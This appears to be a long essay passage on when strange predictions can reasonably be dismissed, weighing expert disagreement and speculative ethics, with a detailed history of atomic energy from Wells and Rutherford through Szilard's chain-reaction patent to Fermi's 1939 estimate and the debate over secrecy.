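Alexander is more worried about what happens when experts use such a rule secretly. He imagines an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes raise false alarms, while others always say it won't erupt. Someone who always says no has about a 96% chance of getting through a forty-year career without a mistake. The queen promotes those people and loses confidence in the honest ones, so by the time the volcano erupts, nobody is left who would have warned her.

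The confident experts also make everyone else too confident. Suppose a person is 99.9% sure that there will be no eruption and then hears several experts agree. If the experts had examined the volcano, their agreement would justify more certainty. But if they always say no, their agreement is equally likely whether or not an eruption is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person should stay at 99.9%.

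Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that these rules are both more useful and less accurate than Alexander suggests. A guard who knows that noises are nearly always the wind can ignore small ones and still respond to breaking glass. Mowshowitz also argues that a rule's accuracy depends on which claims it covers. A rule against perpetual-motion machines is always right, but one against unusual treatments for Covid is much less reliable, because no law of nature prevents an existing drug from working against a new disease. He doubts that someone who dismissed every strange idea of that kind would be right even 90% of the time.

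They also disagree about how the futurist would score. Alexander says he would have the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If 5 of 100 claims come true, always saying 0% scores 0.05 and always saying 5% scores 0.0475, so dismissing every claim makes the score only slightly worse. Mowshowitz objects that a single surprise would ruin the futurist's record. He is right if people multiply together the probabilities the futurist gave to the actual outcomes, since one forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the product zero. The futurist's reputation therefore depends largely on how severely people penalize misplaced certainty.

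Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people have to decide when they may dismiss a claim without studying it. Alexander discusses this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. If someone rejects evolution without further thought because it seems obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans, they are making a mistake. One suggestion is to rely on others to challenge such mistakes, but Alexander calls this "a coward's way out" because it assumes that others will be less lazy.

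### When the experts disagree

People who lack the training to check a mechanism may have to rely on experts, who sometimes disagree. In UnHerd in 2025, the science writer Tom Chivers asked what an educated layperson in the early 1930s should have believed about atomic energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued as early as 1909 that atoms could release enormous amounts of energy, while Rutherford, his former collaborator, thought the idea of using it was nonsense. The layperson could not judge between them and could easily have picked the expert who confirmed an existing opinion. Chivers argues that the layperson should have been significantly uncertain, and that anyone unsure whether a technology could destroy the world should be a bit scared.

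Chivers makes the same argument about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, have warned that it could cause human extinction, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Chivers expects humanity to survive and the effects of AI to be mostly good, but he objects to anyone being sure that the danger is imaginary.

A claim can be uncertain without having a 50% chance of being true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim starts with a 5% chance of being true, and that experts like Soddy support 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. His support has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance to 24%. If experts like Rutherford reject 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones, his rejection has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the chance to about 14%. The layperson should still think the claim is probably false,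 but almost three times as likely to be true as before. A 14% chance is high enough to worry about when the claim is that a weapon could destroy cities.

The calculation treats the two opinions as separate evidence, and its result would be very different if the supporter endorsed almost anything. Many subjects have a qualified dissenter, so disagreement alone is weak evidence. Chivers's argument works best when the experts on both sides know the relevant field and have given reasons that other experts take seriously.

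### Roache's reply to Nordmann

Experts who agree on how likely a claim is to come true may still disagree about how much attention it deserves. Nordmann had three objections to speculative ethics: it makes remote possibilities seem inevitable, it wastes scarce ethical concern, and it raises questions about transformed human beings that nobody can make sense of. In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied mainly to the complaint about waste. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that what matters is whether people direct their efforts toward what is most valuable.

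As King and colleagues reconstruct it, Roache's argument starts from the premise that some possible futures would bring great harm or great good. People need ethical analysis to work out which ones, so that they can avoid the harm and pursue the good. If ethicists waited until a technology arrived, they could help solve the resulting problems but would have little influence over which technologies people developed. Roache adds that judgments about what is currently useful are also unreliable, since fashion and prejudice affect them.

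King and colleagues agree that some speculative possibilities deserve attention, but object that the argument does not identify which ones. They say ethicists would have to evaluate every possibility, however unlikely, to find them. This seems to overstate the work required, since a quick look is enough to set many aside. But that quick look has to include a judgment about likelihood, so Roache cannot rely on value alone.

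Roache gives the example of rescuers who search for a child trapped in a cave even when they are unlikely to find the child alive. She takes this to show that a valuable outcome can justify effort despite poor odds. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search every cave at once. The rescuers should then start where they are most likely to succeed. Ethicists are in a similar position because they always have more problems than they have time to work on.

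Roache also gives the example of bacteria becoming resistant to all antibiotics, a future problem that she says people are right to work on now. King and colleagues answer that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so someone who put present problems first would work on resistance too. But they concede her general point that people who consider only current and imminent problems may fail to prepare for serious harm. They end up favoring present problems unless a future one is important enough to take priority. Roache's position may be close to theirs, since she accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time.

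She sets aside Nordmann's other two objections, saying that neither makes a compelling case against speculation by itself. She also suspects, without explaining why, that the problem of unintelligible questions does not exist. She is right that people can discuss a remote possibility without treating it as inevitable. But exaggerated probabilities are a problem for her own proposal. Suppose a future danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as an existing problem. If it has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, its expected harm is ten times that of the existing problem, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm is only a hundredth as large. Someone misled about the chance by a vivid story will put effort in the wrong place, even if they have excellent values.

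Later defenders of speculation have made part of Nordmann's complaint a standard for good work. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) argue that imagined technologies can test moral principles and expose present injustices. For example, ethicists have used the idea of artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy, to examine how doctors already treat pregnant patients. But Johnson and Romanis require scholars to explain where the value of their speculation comes from and to avoid writing as if a technology were bound to arrive. Grunwald likewise argues that ethicists who rely on assumptions about the future need to examine what anyone can know about them.

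Speculation may also be the only way to start when nobody can list the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes advanced AI as such a case and proposes that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes, then analyze them. This can partly remedy what Clarke called a failure of imagination by producing possibilities nobody had considered, but analysts still have to show which ones are likely enough to matter.

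### What the two sides dispute

Four questions still divide people who would discount strange claims from people who would not.

**Were past dismissals unreasonable at the time?** Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common than failures of imagination, which would mean that most of the experts he criticized already had the facts they needed. Testing this requires establishing what each expert knew and could have looked up. Campbell, for example, could have read Goddard's work, while Comte was writing before the spectroscope was available.

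The more often strange predictions come true, the stronger the case for following Yudkowsky's advice to say "I don't know" instead of doubting them all.

Chivers points out that H.G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel before anyone knew how to build one, and asks whether that made them false. It did not, but ideas from fiction might still come true less often than similar ideas from other sources. If they do, an idea's origin in fiction is evidence against it, though a good explanation of how it would work could outweigh that evidence.

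While the answer is unknown, Nordmann would give priority to technologies that already exist, and Roache to whatever has the most value at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that not every remote chance of death deserves attention, but they do not consider 10% remote. For chances between one in a million and 10%, the decision depends on what preparation would cost and whether people could safely wait for better evidence.

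## Atomic energy from Wells's novel to Szilard's abandoned patent, 1903 to 1938

Clarke excused Rutherford for dismissing atomic power because nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Whether this is a good excuse depends on what Rutherford said, what physicists knew at the time, and what they could have found out if they had looked. This dismissal is better documented than most because Leo Szilard spent five years looking for a way to release atomic energy and left a patent, letters and recollections of how he failed.

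### The energy in radium

In the early 1900s, Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy discovered in Montreal that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. Soddy recalled that when he called the process transmutation, Rutherford warned him, "They'll have our heads off as alchemists." John Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, cautions that Soddy told the story some fifty years later, to a biographer who favored him, so the exact words may be wrong. The resemblance to alchemy did the theory little harm. The historian Helge Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, reports that most physicists accepted it remarkably smoothly, although some chemists and the leading French specialists resisted. Rutherford and Soddy had measured how quickly radioactive substances lost their activity, and other laboratories could repeat the measurements.

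According to Kragh, the two men also calculated in 1903 that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year. That is ten times what a gram of nitroglycerin releases when it explodes, and the radium continues for centuries. They called this "atomic energy" and believed that all atoms contained it, even those that are not radioactive. They also suggested that it might keep the sun shining. So thirty years before his famous remark, Rutherford had helped to provide direct evidence that the energy existed.

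Radium released its energy too slowly to be of much use. A gram giving off 15,000 calories a year produces about two thousandths of a watt, so a 60-watt lamp would need 30 kilograms of radium, far more than anyone had isolated. Nobody knew how to make radium decay faster, or how to get any energy out of ordinary atoms.

Soddy presented the problem to the public in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). He compared it to the one faced by early humans, who probably knew fire from natural blazes before they learned to kindle it. The comparison is a good argument that a natural process need not remain beyond human control, but it doesn't show that people will learn to control any particular one. In the title of a 1912 article, Soddy called transmutation "the vital problem of the future".

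### The bomb in Wells's novel

H.G. Wells (1914) turned Soddy's hopes into a novel, *The World Set Free*. He wrote it in 1913, dedicated it to Soddy's book and acknowledged that it owed "long passages" to the book's eleventh chapter. In a preface he called it one of three "fantasias of possibility", a more modest description than prophecy.

In *Chapter the First*, a scientist named Holsten solves the problem of "inducing radio-activity in the heavier elements" in 1933 by making a speck of bismuth explode, and the bismuth eventually turns into gold. By 1953 the discovery has become practical, and atomic engines run industry, trains, cars and aircraft. The engines also wreck the old economy, and in the war that follows, atomic bombs destroy the great capitals.

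Wells's bombs contain an invented heavy element, Carolinum, which gives off half its energy in seventeen days, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on. A Carolinum bomb therefore keeps exploding for weeks, and the ground around it stays radioactive for years. *H.G. Wells’ The World Set Free (1914)*, an essay on the blog Skulls in the Stars, points out that real bombs do not work this way. With a half-life of seventeen days, Carolinum would release only about one two-millionth of its energy in the first second, while a real bomb releases nearly all of its energy in far less than a second.

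Wells's bomb runs on radioactive decay, in which atoms break down independently, at a rate that depends only on the isotope. In a nuclear chain reaction, the neutrons from one reaction set off others, so the rate can grow. The decay in Wells's bomb does spread by itself, because the outer layer releases a substance called "inducive" that starts the next layer. But once started, the atoms decay at a fixed rate. Wells could hardly have described a neutron chain reaction, because physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932.

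A careful reader in 1914 thus had good reason to believe that atoms contained the energy, but no reason to believe in Holsten's method. Szilard later admired Wells for putting the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934, so Wells was very nearly right, but this is best regarded as luck because nothing known in 1913 could have told him the date.

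### What Rutherford called moonshine

In 1919 Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation. He had fired alpha particles (helium nuclei given off by radioactive substances) at nitrogen and knocked out hydrogen nuclei. Two years later the physicist O. W. Richardson told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that atomic energy would provide "an illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921). Nordmann later accused other writers of leaving out that condition.

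Rutherford was more doubtful. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper article that draws on the Manchester Guardian, reports his reasoning that uranium and thorium release energy on their own, but most other elements have already settled into equilibrium.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working under Rutherford at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. The press was excited, and New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts a claim that splitting the atom could multiply electrical power 160 times. The figure is about right for one successful collision. A proton accelerated through 100,000 volts carries 100,000 electron volts of energy, and the pieces of the lithium nucleus it splits carry about 17 million. But nearly all the protons fail to split a nucleus.

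Cockcroft and Walton's estimate was on the order of one success for every billion protons at 250,000 volts. The energy balance for a billion protons is then:

energy supplied = 1,000,000,000 × 250,000 = 250 trillion electron volts

energy released = 1 × 17,000,000 = 17 million electron volts

The experimenters therefore had to supply about 15 million times as much energy as they got back. They would have broken even only if about one proton in 70 had split a nucleus. Even if the estimated yield had been a thousand times too low, the process would still have used about 15,000 times as much energy as it released.

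A better accelerator could not close a gap of that size. Nuclei are tiny and their positive charge repels protons, so most protons lose their energy to the target's electrons before they reach a nucleus. Neutrons have no charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. But physicists in 1933 made neutrons by bombarding other nuclei, which was just as wasteful, so the discovery of the neutron did not by itself improve the energy balance.

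Rutherford spoke to the British Association in Leicester on September 11, 1933, and his remark about atomic energy survives in several versions. The blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) sets those in The Times and Nature side by side. The passage in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography does not contain the word "moonshine". Another version limits the remark to present knowledge, and a later scholarly reference links it to both The New York Times of September 12, 1933 and Rutherford's *The Newer Alchemy* (1937), a short book expanded from a November 1936 lecture.

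| Version | Words attributed to Rutherford | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The Times, September 12, 1933 | "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way" | Power from the processes he had just described |
| Nature, September 16, 1933 | "such expectations are the merest moonshine" | Power from "atomic transmutations", with no method or date given |
| Eve's biography, 1939 | "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so" | Commercial control of atomic energy, probably forever |
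| Present-knowledge version | "with the means at present at our disposal and within present knowledge" | Use of atomic energy for now |

The Times version includes the reasoning in the calculation above. It says that a single collision may release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that this does not happen on average. It then describes people who look for power in transforming atoms as "talking moonshine". Newspapers that shortened the speech made it more sweeping. The Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a cable report of 56 words, said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The New York Herald Tribune's headline, quoted in Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes*, called an atom-powered world "absurd".

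Rutherford was right if he meant that bombarding atoms with protons would never release more energy than it used, and also if he meant that nobody could use atomic energy with the knowledge of 1933. Europhysics News (2011) similarly argues that the remark is true of a single reaction and that only a chain reaction changes the conclusion. But if Eve's wording is accurate, Rutherford also made a forecast with no time limit. His calculation could not support it, because the failure of one method is little evidence against methods nobody has thought of. He was more careful in *The Newer Alchemy*. He still saw little hope in bombardment, but he wrote that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity for little energy, which a chain reaction does.

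The historian John Jenkin goes further. According to the summary of his paper on the remark in *Advent calendar #23*, Rutherford knew there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons. Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's public pessimism was "a quite deliberate policy" to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says Rutherford feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

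Rutherford may well have had that fear, but the arithmetic is enough to explain the remark in The Times. Eve's "ever" is harder to explain that way. It could be deliberate discouragement, as Jenkin's argument would suggest, or an ordinary overstatement by a man who disliked newspaper excitement about his work.

The question matters to Chivers's imagined layperson, who had to choose between Soddy and Rutherford. With the earlier invented figures, Rutherford's rejection lowered the layperson's estimate from 24% to about 14%. If Rutherford would have rejected the idea in public whether or not he believed it, his rejection was no evidence and the estimate should have stayed at 24%. But a layperson in 1933 had no way to know whether he would have done so.

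### Szilard's idea

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who left Germany soon after the Reichstag fire of 1933 and helped set up an organization in London that found posts for other refugee scholars. Once it was running without him, he seriously considered becoming a biologist.

Szilard had read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. Around 1960, he recalled that it had made a great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". He had not yet worked in nuclear physics, and the book did not make him wonder whether what it described could happen. His reaction was sensible, since the story relied on an invented element.

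Atomic energy came up again that year when Szilard talked with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had arranged for Wells's books to appear in German. Mandl thought that only a heroic project to leave the Earth could save people from endless wars. Szilard wasn't sure he agreed, but replied that if he did, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

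In the autumn of 1933, Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. He remembered the speech as dismissing anyone who talked about releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale, a broader claim than The Times reported. He was thinking about it as he walked through London and stopped at a red light near Southampton Row. He later said that as he crossed the street, it occurred to him that some element might give off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. A large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction.

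The exact date of Szilard's idea is uncertain. Richard Rhodes, in chapter 1, "Moonshine", of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), places it on the morning of September 12, when The Times printed its report of the speech, but Szilard himself was unsure whether the speech had been in August, September or October. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* also questions whether the idea came in a lone flash of insight, and traces it to exchanges between disciplines. Chemists had been studying chemical chain reactions since 1913, so Szilard had a model to adapt.

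His idea addressed the weakness in proton bombardment, which was that the experimenter had to use energy to fire every proton, including the billion or so that failed. In a chain reaction, the experimenter supplies only the first few neutrons, and the reactions produce the rest.

Whether this works depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation that each neutron in the previous generation produces. If the factor is *k*, then after *n* generations:

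number of neutrons = starting number × *k*ⁿ

If each neutron produces two in the next generation, one neutron becomes 1,024 after ten generations and about a million after twenty. If each produces 0.9 on average, a thousand neutrons shrink to about 349 after ten generations, and the reaction dies out. Each starting neutron then leads to about ten neutrons in total, including itself, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. A tenfold gain would not make up for a shortfall of a factor of millions.

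An element that emits two neutrons for each one absorbed has a factor below 2, because some neutrons escape or enter nuclei that do not react. If 55% of them cause another reaction, the factor is 1.1 and the reaction grows. At 45%, the factor is 0.9 and the reaction dies out. Szilard specified a large mass to reduce the share of neutrons that escapes. Doubling the diameter of a sphere makes its volume eight times as large but its surface only four times as large, so a smaller share gets out. The reaction grows only if the mass is above a certain size.

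All but one step of Szilard's mechanism followed from known physics or simple arithmetic. The remaining step required an element that behaved as he needed, and he had no evidence that one existed.

### Beryllium and the secret patent

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² implies that a nucleus can release energy by breaking up only if the pieces weigh less than the original. According to the masses published at the time, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than two helium nuclei and a neutron combined, so it should have been able to split into them and release energy. Szilard supposed that a passing neutron might trigger the split.

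Szilard's reasoning about beryllium was sound, but it relied on a published mass for helium that other people had measured incorrectly. By modern figures, the pieces of a beryllium nucleus weigh about 0.02% more than the nucleus itself, so splitting it consumes energy. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error in the helium mass. Szilard said that Bethe's discovery mattered to everyone in the field, because nobody could understand why a nucleus that was able to fall apart didn't.

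Szilard told the physicist Patrick Blackett that someone should obtain a large mass of beryllium, which was then expensive and hard to find, and test it. As Szilard remembered it, Blackett answered, "you will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England", though a physicist in Russia might get the money. The physicist G. P. Thomson was no more enthusiastic. Blackett was judging the chances of funding as much as the physics, and the experiment he discouraged would have failed.

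Szilard applied for patents in the spring of 1934. He wanted to keep the one on chain reactions secret, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty. He said he understood what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells's novel, though the novel gave him no method for producing one.

Szilard's letter of March 1934 to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of an electrical company, is better evidence of his thinking than recollections from decades later. He enclosed some pages of Wells's novel and joked that it was all moonshine, then said that the writers' forecast of industrial uses might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He accepted that physicists had conclusive arguments against creating new sources of energy at present, but added, "I am not so sure whether they do not miss the point." Szilard therefore agreed with Rutherford about what was possible in 1934 but disagreed with him about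 how much that showed about the future.

Beryllium was only one of the 92 known elements, and Szilard thought the reasonable course was to test them all. The work seemed boring to him, and he hoped to hire someone to do it. He asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the Zionist leader, for £2,000, then about $10,000. Weizmann consulted the chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought the experiment should be done, but Weizmann could not raise the money. Szilard did not learn this until he and Weizmann met again after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

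In the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed radium from St. Bartholomew's Hospital in London and worked with T. A. Chalmers, a member of its staff. They showed that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium. Because these neutrons are slow, physicists could bombard an element with them and recognize any fast neutrons it emitted in response. The work made Szilard's reputation as a nuclear physicist and led to a fellowship at Oxford.

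He did not use the method on uranium. Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and believed he had made new, heavier elements. Other leading laboratories spent years studying these supposed elements, which were really fragments of split uranium nuclei. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but few people paid attention.

The hopes of the early 1920s had faded outside the laboratories. *Lord Rutherford Explores the Atom*, a 1936 newspaper article, recalled promises that a split atom would either set the world on fire or drive all its machinery. Rutherford had been splitting atoms since 1919, and the results seemed "useless". In April 1936, Science News ran the headline *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses*.

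Szilard's search ended with indium, which seemed to produce more radioactive varieties than it should when neutrons struck it. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, in 1938 explained this without any splitting of nuclei. On December 21 of that year, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

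That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium they had bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as fission. Szilard heard about it in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner and saw at once that the fragments should give off neutrons. Everything Wells had predicted, he recalled, "appeared suddenly real to me". On January 26 he sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

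### Was it reasonable to dismiss him?

The historian Alex Wellerstein studied the patent and concluded that dismissing it in 1934 or 1935 would have been completely reasonable. In his view, it did not describe a bomb and hardly described a reactor. Szilard's main example relies on a pair of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. In this scheme, a carbon nucleus absorbs the pair and gives off a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and gives off another pair, which the next carbon nucleus absorbs.

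Even if such pairs had been available, each reaction would have led to at most one more (a multiplication factor of 1), and fewer on average after any losses, so the reaction would not have grown. Wellerstein calculated that one round of the two reactions would release about 3.3 million electron volts, roughly a hundredth of the energy from one fission. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, which would allow growth, but calculations from modern atomic masses show that this reaction absorbs energy.

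In the comments below Wellerstein's assessment, a reader named Gene, who had studied Szilard's patents, defended him. Gene pointed out that paired neutrons were a serious idea, which Rutherford had proposed in 1920, and that the beryllium reaction looked possible with the masses published at the time. Szilard had named three likely elements, beryllium, bromine and uranium, and uranium was correct. He had also written that he could produce an explosion if the material was thicker than a "critical value", which Gene considered a description of a bomb. Gene explained the patent's vagueness by noting that inventors draft broadly so that competitors can't get around their claims.

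Wellerstein replied that Gene was using hindsight to pick out the correct parts. Szilard's application of March 1934 did mention uranium and thorium in connection with chains of ordinary neutrons. But he chose them because they emit alpha particles, which shows that their nuclei have energy to release but not that a neutron will split them. Among so many guesses, one correct element is weak evidence of insight. Wellerstein also thought that Szilard had no strong grounds for expecting a bomb, since he didn't know whether the reactions would be fast enough. But he credited Szilard's years of thinking about chain reactions with preparing him to see what fission meant as soon as he heard of it.

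Wellerstein's argument about the patent's contents is stronger than Gene's, but Gene made another point that is harder to answer. The patent was secret, so the physicists who ignored Szilard had not read it, and the faults Wellerstein found in it can't justify their dismissal. Gene thought they simply believed that atomic energy was impossible, and cited a remark attributed to the scientist Henry Tizard: "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?" If Tizard said this, he was expressing disbelief without giving a reason, though one reported remark can't show what most physicists thought. Their dismissal has to be judged by what they knew, which differed for each part of Szilard's claim.

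After 1903 no one had a good reason to deny that atoms contain enormous energy, and Rutherford did not deny it. No known law of nature ruled out releasing that energy on a large scale. Bickerton had shown only that nitroglycerin could not lift itself out of the Earth's gravity, and Rutherford's calculation likewise applied only to particles that an experimenter has to accelerate one by one. Anyone who concluded from it that atomic power was impossible in principle went beyond the evidence of 1933.

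Doubt about the mechanism was much better founded. Nobody had proposed a workable one before Szilard, and his was good but needed a suitable element. Physicists who thought it unlikely that any of the 92 elements would do were reasonable, but they had less excuse for not checking. A search of every element would have included uranium, and from the summer of 1934 Szilard had the right kind of neutron source for detecting the neutrons it emits. He used the same method successfully after the discovery of fission. It would be unfair to blame people for failing to guess that uranium was the answer, but they could have seen at the time that the search was worth £2,000, because Polanyi said then that someone should do the experiment. Szilard shares some of the responsibility, since he trusted Fermi's account of uranium and did not test the element himself.

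Nobody had evidence that could support a date for atomic energy. Wells expected atomic industry by 1953, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951, but it worked by a process he had not imagined. If Rutherford did say that people would probably never control atomic energy, the first working reactor proved him wrong nine years later. Yet on December 21, 1938, even Szilard, the most persistent believer in the chain reaction, had just given up on it.

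## How physicists acted on an uncertain danger, 1939 to 1946

The discovery of fission gave Szilard a candidate for the element he had given up looking for, but nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released any neutrons, so a bomb might still have been impossible. For more than a year, the physicists who took the danger seriously had to decide how to act on it when nobody had demonstrated it or ruled it out. In 1942 some of them faced another fantastic possibility, that a bomb would set fire to the air.

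### Fermi's 10%

In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that in January 1939 he wanted to find out whether fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep that from Germany. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, had independently thought of the same possibility and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi to keep the matter secret, and a few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!"

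Rabi and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that people could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

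Some retellings misdate this conversation. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea of 1933 to his approach to Rabi and Fermi, and they describe Hitler as Germany's "new chancellor", though he had held the office for six years by 1939. The date matters for judging Fermi's estimate of 10%. In 1933 nobody could name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and 10% would have been generous. By early 1939 physicists knew that neutrons split uranium, so the open questions were whether fission released more neutrons and whether enough of them would split other nuclei. Szilard already thought it very likely that fission released more neutrons, so he and Fermi disagreed about the odds as well as about what to do.

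Szilard is also the only source for the story. His outline for a memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, survives with a transcript of the tape on which he told it. The two have nearly the same words, but the transcript can't confirm the story because it also comes from him. Notes filed with the transcript give some reason for caution about details. Szilard remembered borrowing $2,000, using it to rent radium and then doing an experiment, but the experiment took place on March 3, 1939, and the check was dated March 9. That mistake is no reason to doubt that the conversation happened, but the exact figure of 10% rests on his memory some twenty years later.

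### Two ideas of caution

Szilard thought the conversation showed a lasting difference between them. Both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking all the necessary precautions.

Fermi's caution protects a scientist from announcing something false. It is usually a good habit in physics, where wrong claims waste other people's time and there is usually no harm in waiting for proof. Szilard's caution protects people from being unprepared, and in 1939 waiting for proof could have meant waiting until Germany had a bomb. A person can be cautious in both ways by preparing for something they think is probably false. Rabi seems to have taken this view. He did not dispute the 10% estimate, but he thought it was too high to ignore.

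Fermi also set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. So did Szilard, who needed a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed the money from a less wealthy friend, an inventor with some royalty income. Columbia let him use its laboratory for three months. Szilard did not know why the university was so cautious when people there knew him well, but he guessed that the idea was "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable".

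Szilard and Walter Zinn, who had built the detector, used Szilard's slow-neutron method from London on uranium and found the fast neutrons in one afternoon. In a later answer preserved with *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard said that fission released about two neutrons for each one the uranium absorbed. Fermi's experiment worked poorly at first because his source gave off fast neutrons, but he saw the new neutrons too after borrowing Szilard's source.

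About a month after Fermi gave his 10% estimate, physicists had observed that uranium emits neutrons when it fissions, but they still didn't know whether a chain reaction was possible.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule for acting under uncertainty compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent:

take the precaution if probability × loss > cost

At 10%, a precaution is worthwhile if the loss it could prevent is more than ten times its cost, so a $2,000 experiment would have to be able to prevent a loss of more than $20,000. Under this rule, Rabi could accept Fermi's number and still object to the word "remote", because whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on what is at stake and the cost of acting.

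However, Fermi's 10% estimate was only for a chain reaction, and other things had to happen before one could kill anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain reaction had a 20% chance of leading to a bomb in the coming war, and that the experiment had a 10% chance of helping to prevent the harm. The combined chance is 10% × 20% × 10%, or 0.2%, so the experiment would be worth its cost if the potential loss were more than 500 times that cost. For a $2,000 experiment, that threshold is $1 million, far less than the loss of a city.

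Any new danger that a precaution creates also counts against it. An afternoon's experiment put almost nobody at risk and replaced a guess with a measurement. Keeping results secret would slow other people's research. The American bomb program was a precaution against a German bomb, and it led to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Someone who agreed with Rabi about the 10% chance could therefore support the experiment without supporting everything that followed.

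The rule becomes useless when the probability is both tiny and made up. Fermi's 10% was also a guess, but the experiment was so cheap that an estimate of 2% or 50% would have led to the same decision. If the imagined loss is the whole human race, a precaution may look essential at one in a million and pointless at one in a trillion, and nobody can tell those probabilities apart by intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some chances of death are too remote to be worth thinking about, but they don't say where the line is, and drawing it requires evidence about the particular danger.

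### The attempt at secrecy

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss chain reactions privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. After the March experiment, he and Zinn sent their result to the Physical Review, and Fermi's group sent theirs, but they asked the journal to delay publication while they decided what to do. Szilard and Edward Teller, a physicist then working in Washington, wanted to withhold the papers. Fermi wanted to publish, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish.

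They were still in Washington when they learned that Joliot's group had sent Nature a report of its own discovery of the neutrons. Fermi now thought it made no sense to withhold the American results. Szilard replied that Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who decided after a few weeks to publish.

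According to Szilard, Pegram did so partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia work, and concluded that the secret was already out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, after Goldhaber promised to keep quiet. The papers appeared on April 15.

Fermi won the argument over publication in 1939, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that he lost it. In the spring of 1940, after Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, Szilard suggested keeping the value secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram agreed with Szilard, and the group did not publish it.

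The cost rule helps explain why a reasonable person might have opposed secrecy in 1939 and accepted it in 1940. Secrecy about the neutrons would have worked only if every capable laboratory joined in. Once Joliot published, withholding the American papers would have concealed much less, however likely a bomb was. So even someone who thought a bomb far more likely than Fermi did could have defended his position that March. The graphite value was easier to keep secret because Columbia could withhold its own measurement without anyone else's consent.

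### The letter to Roosevelt and the lost months

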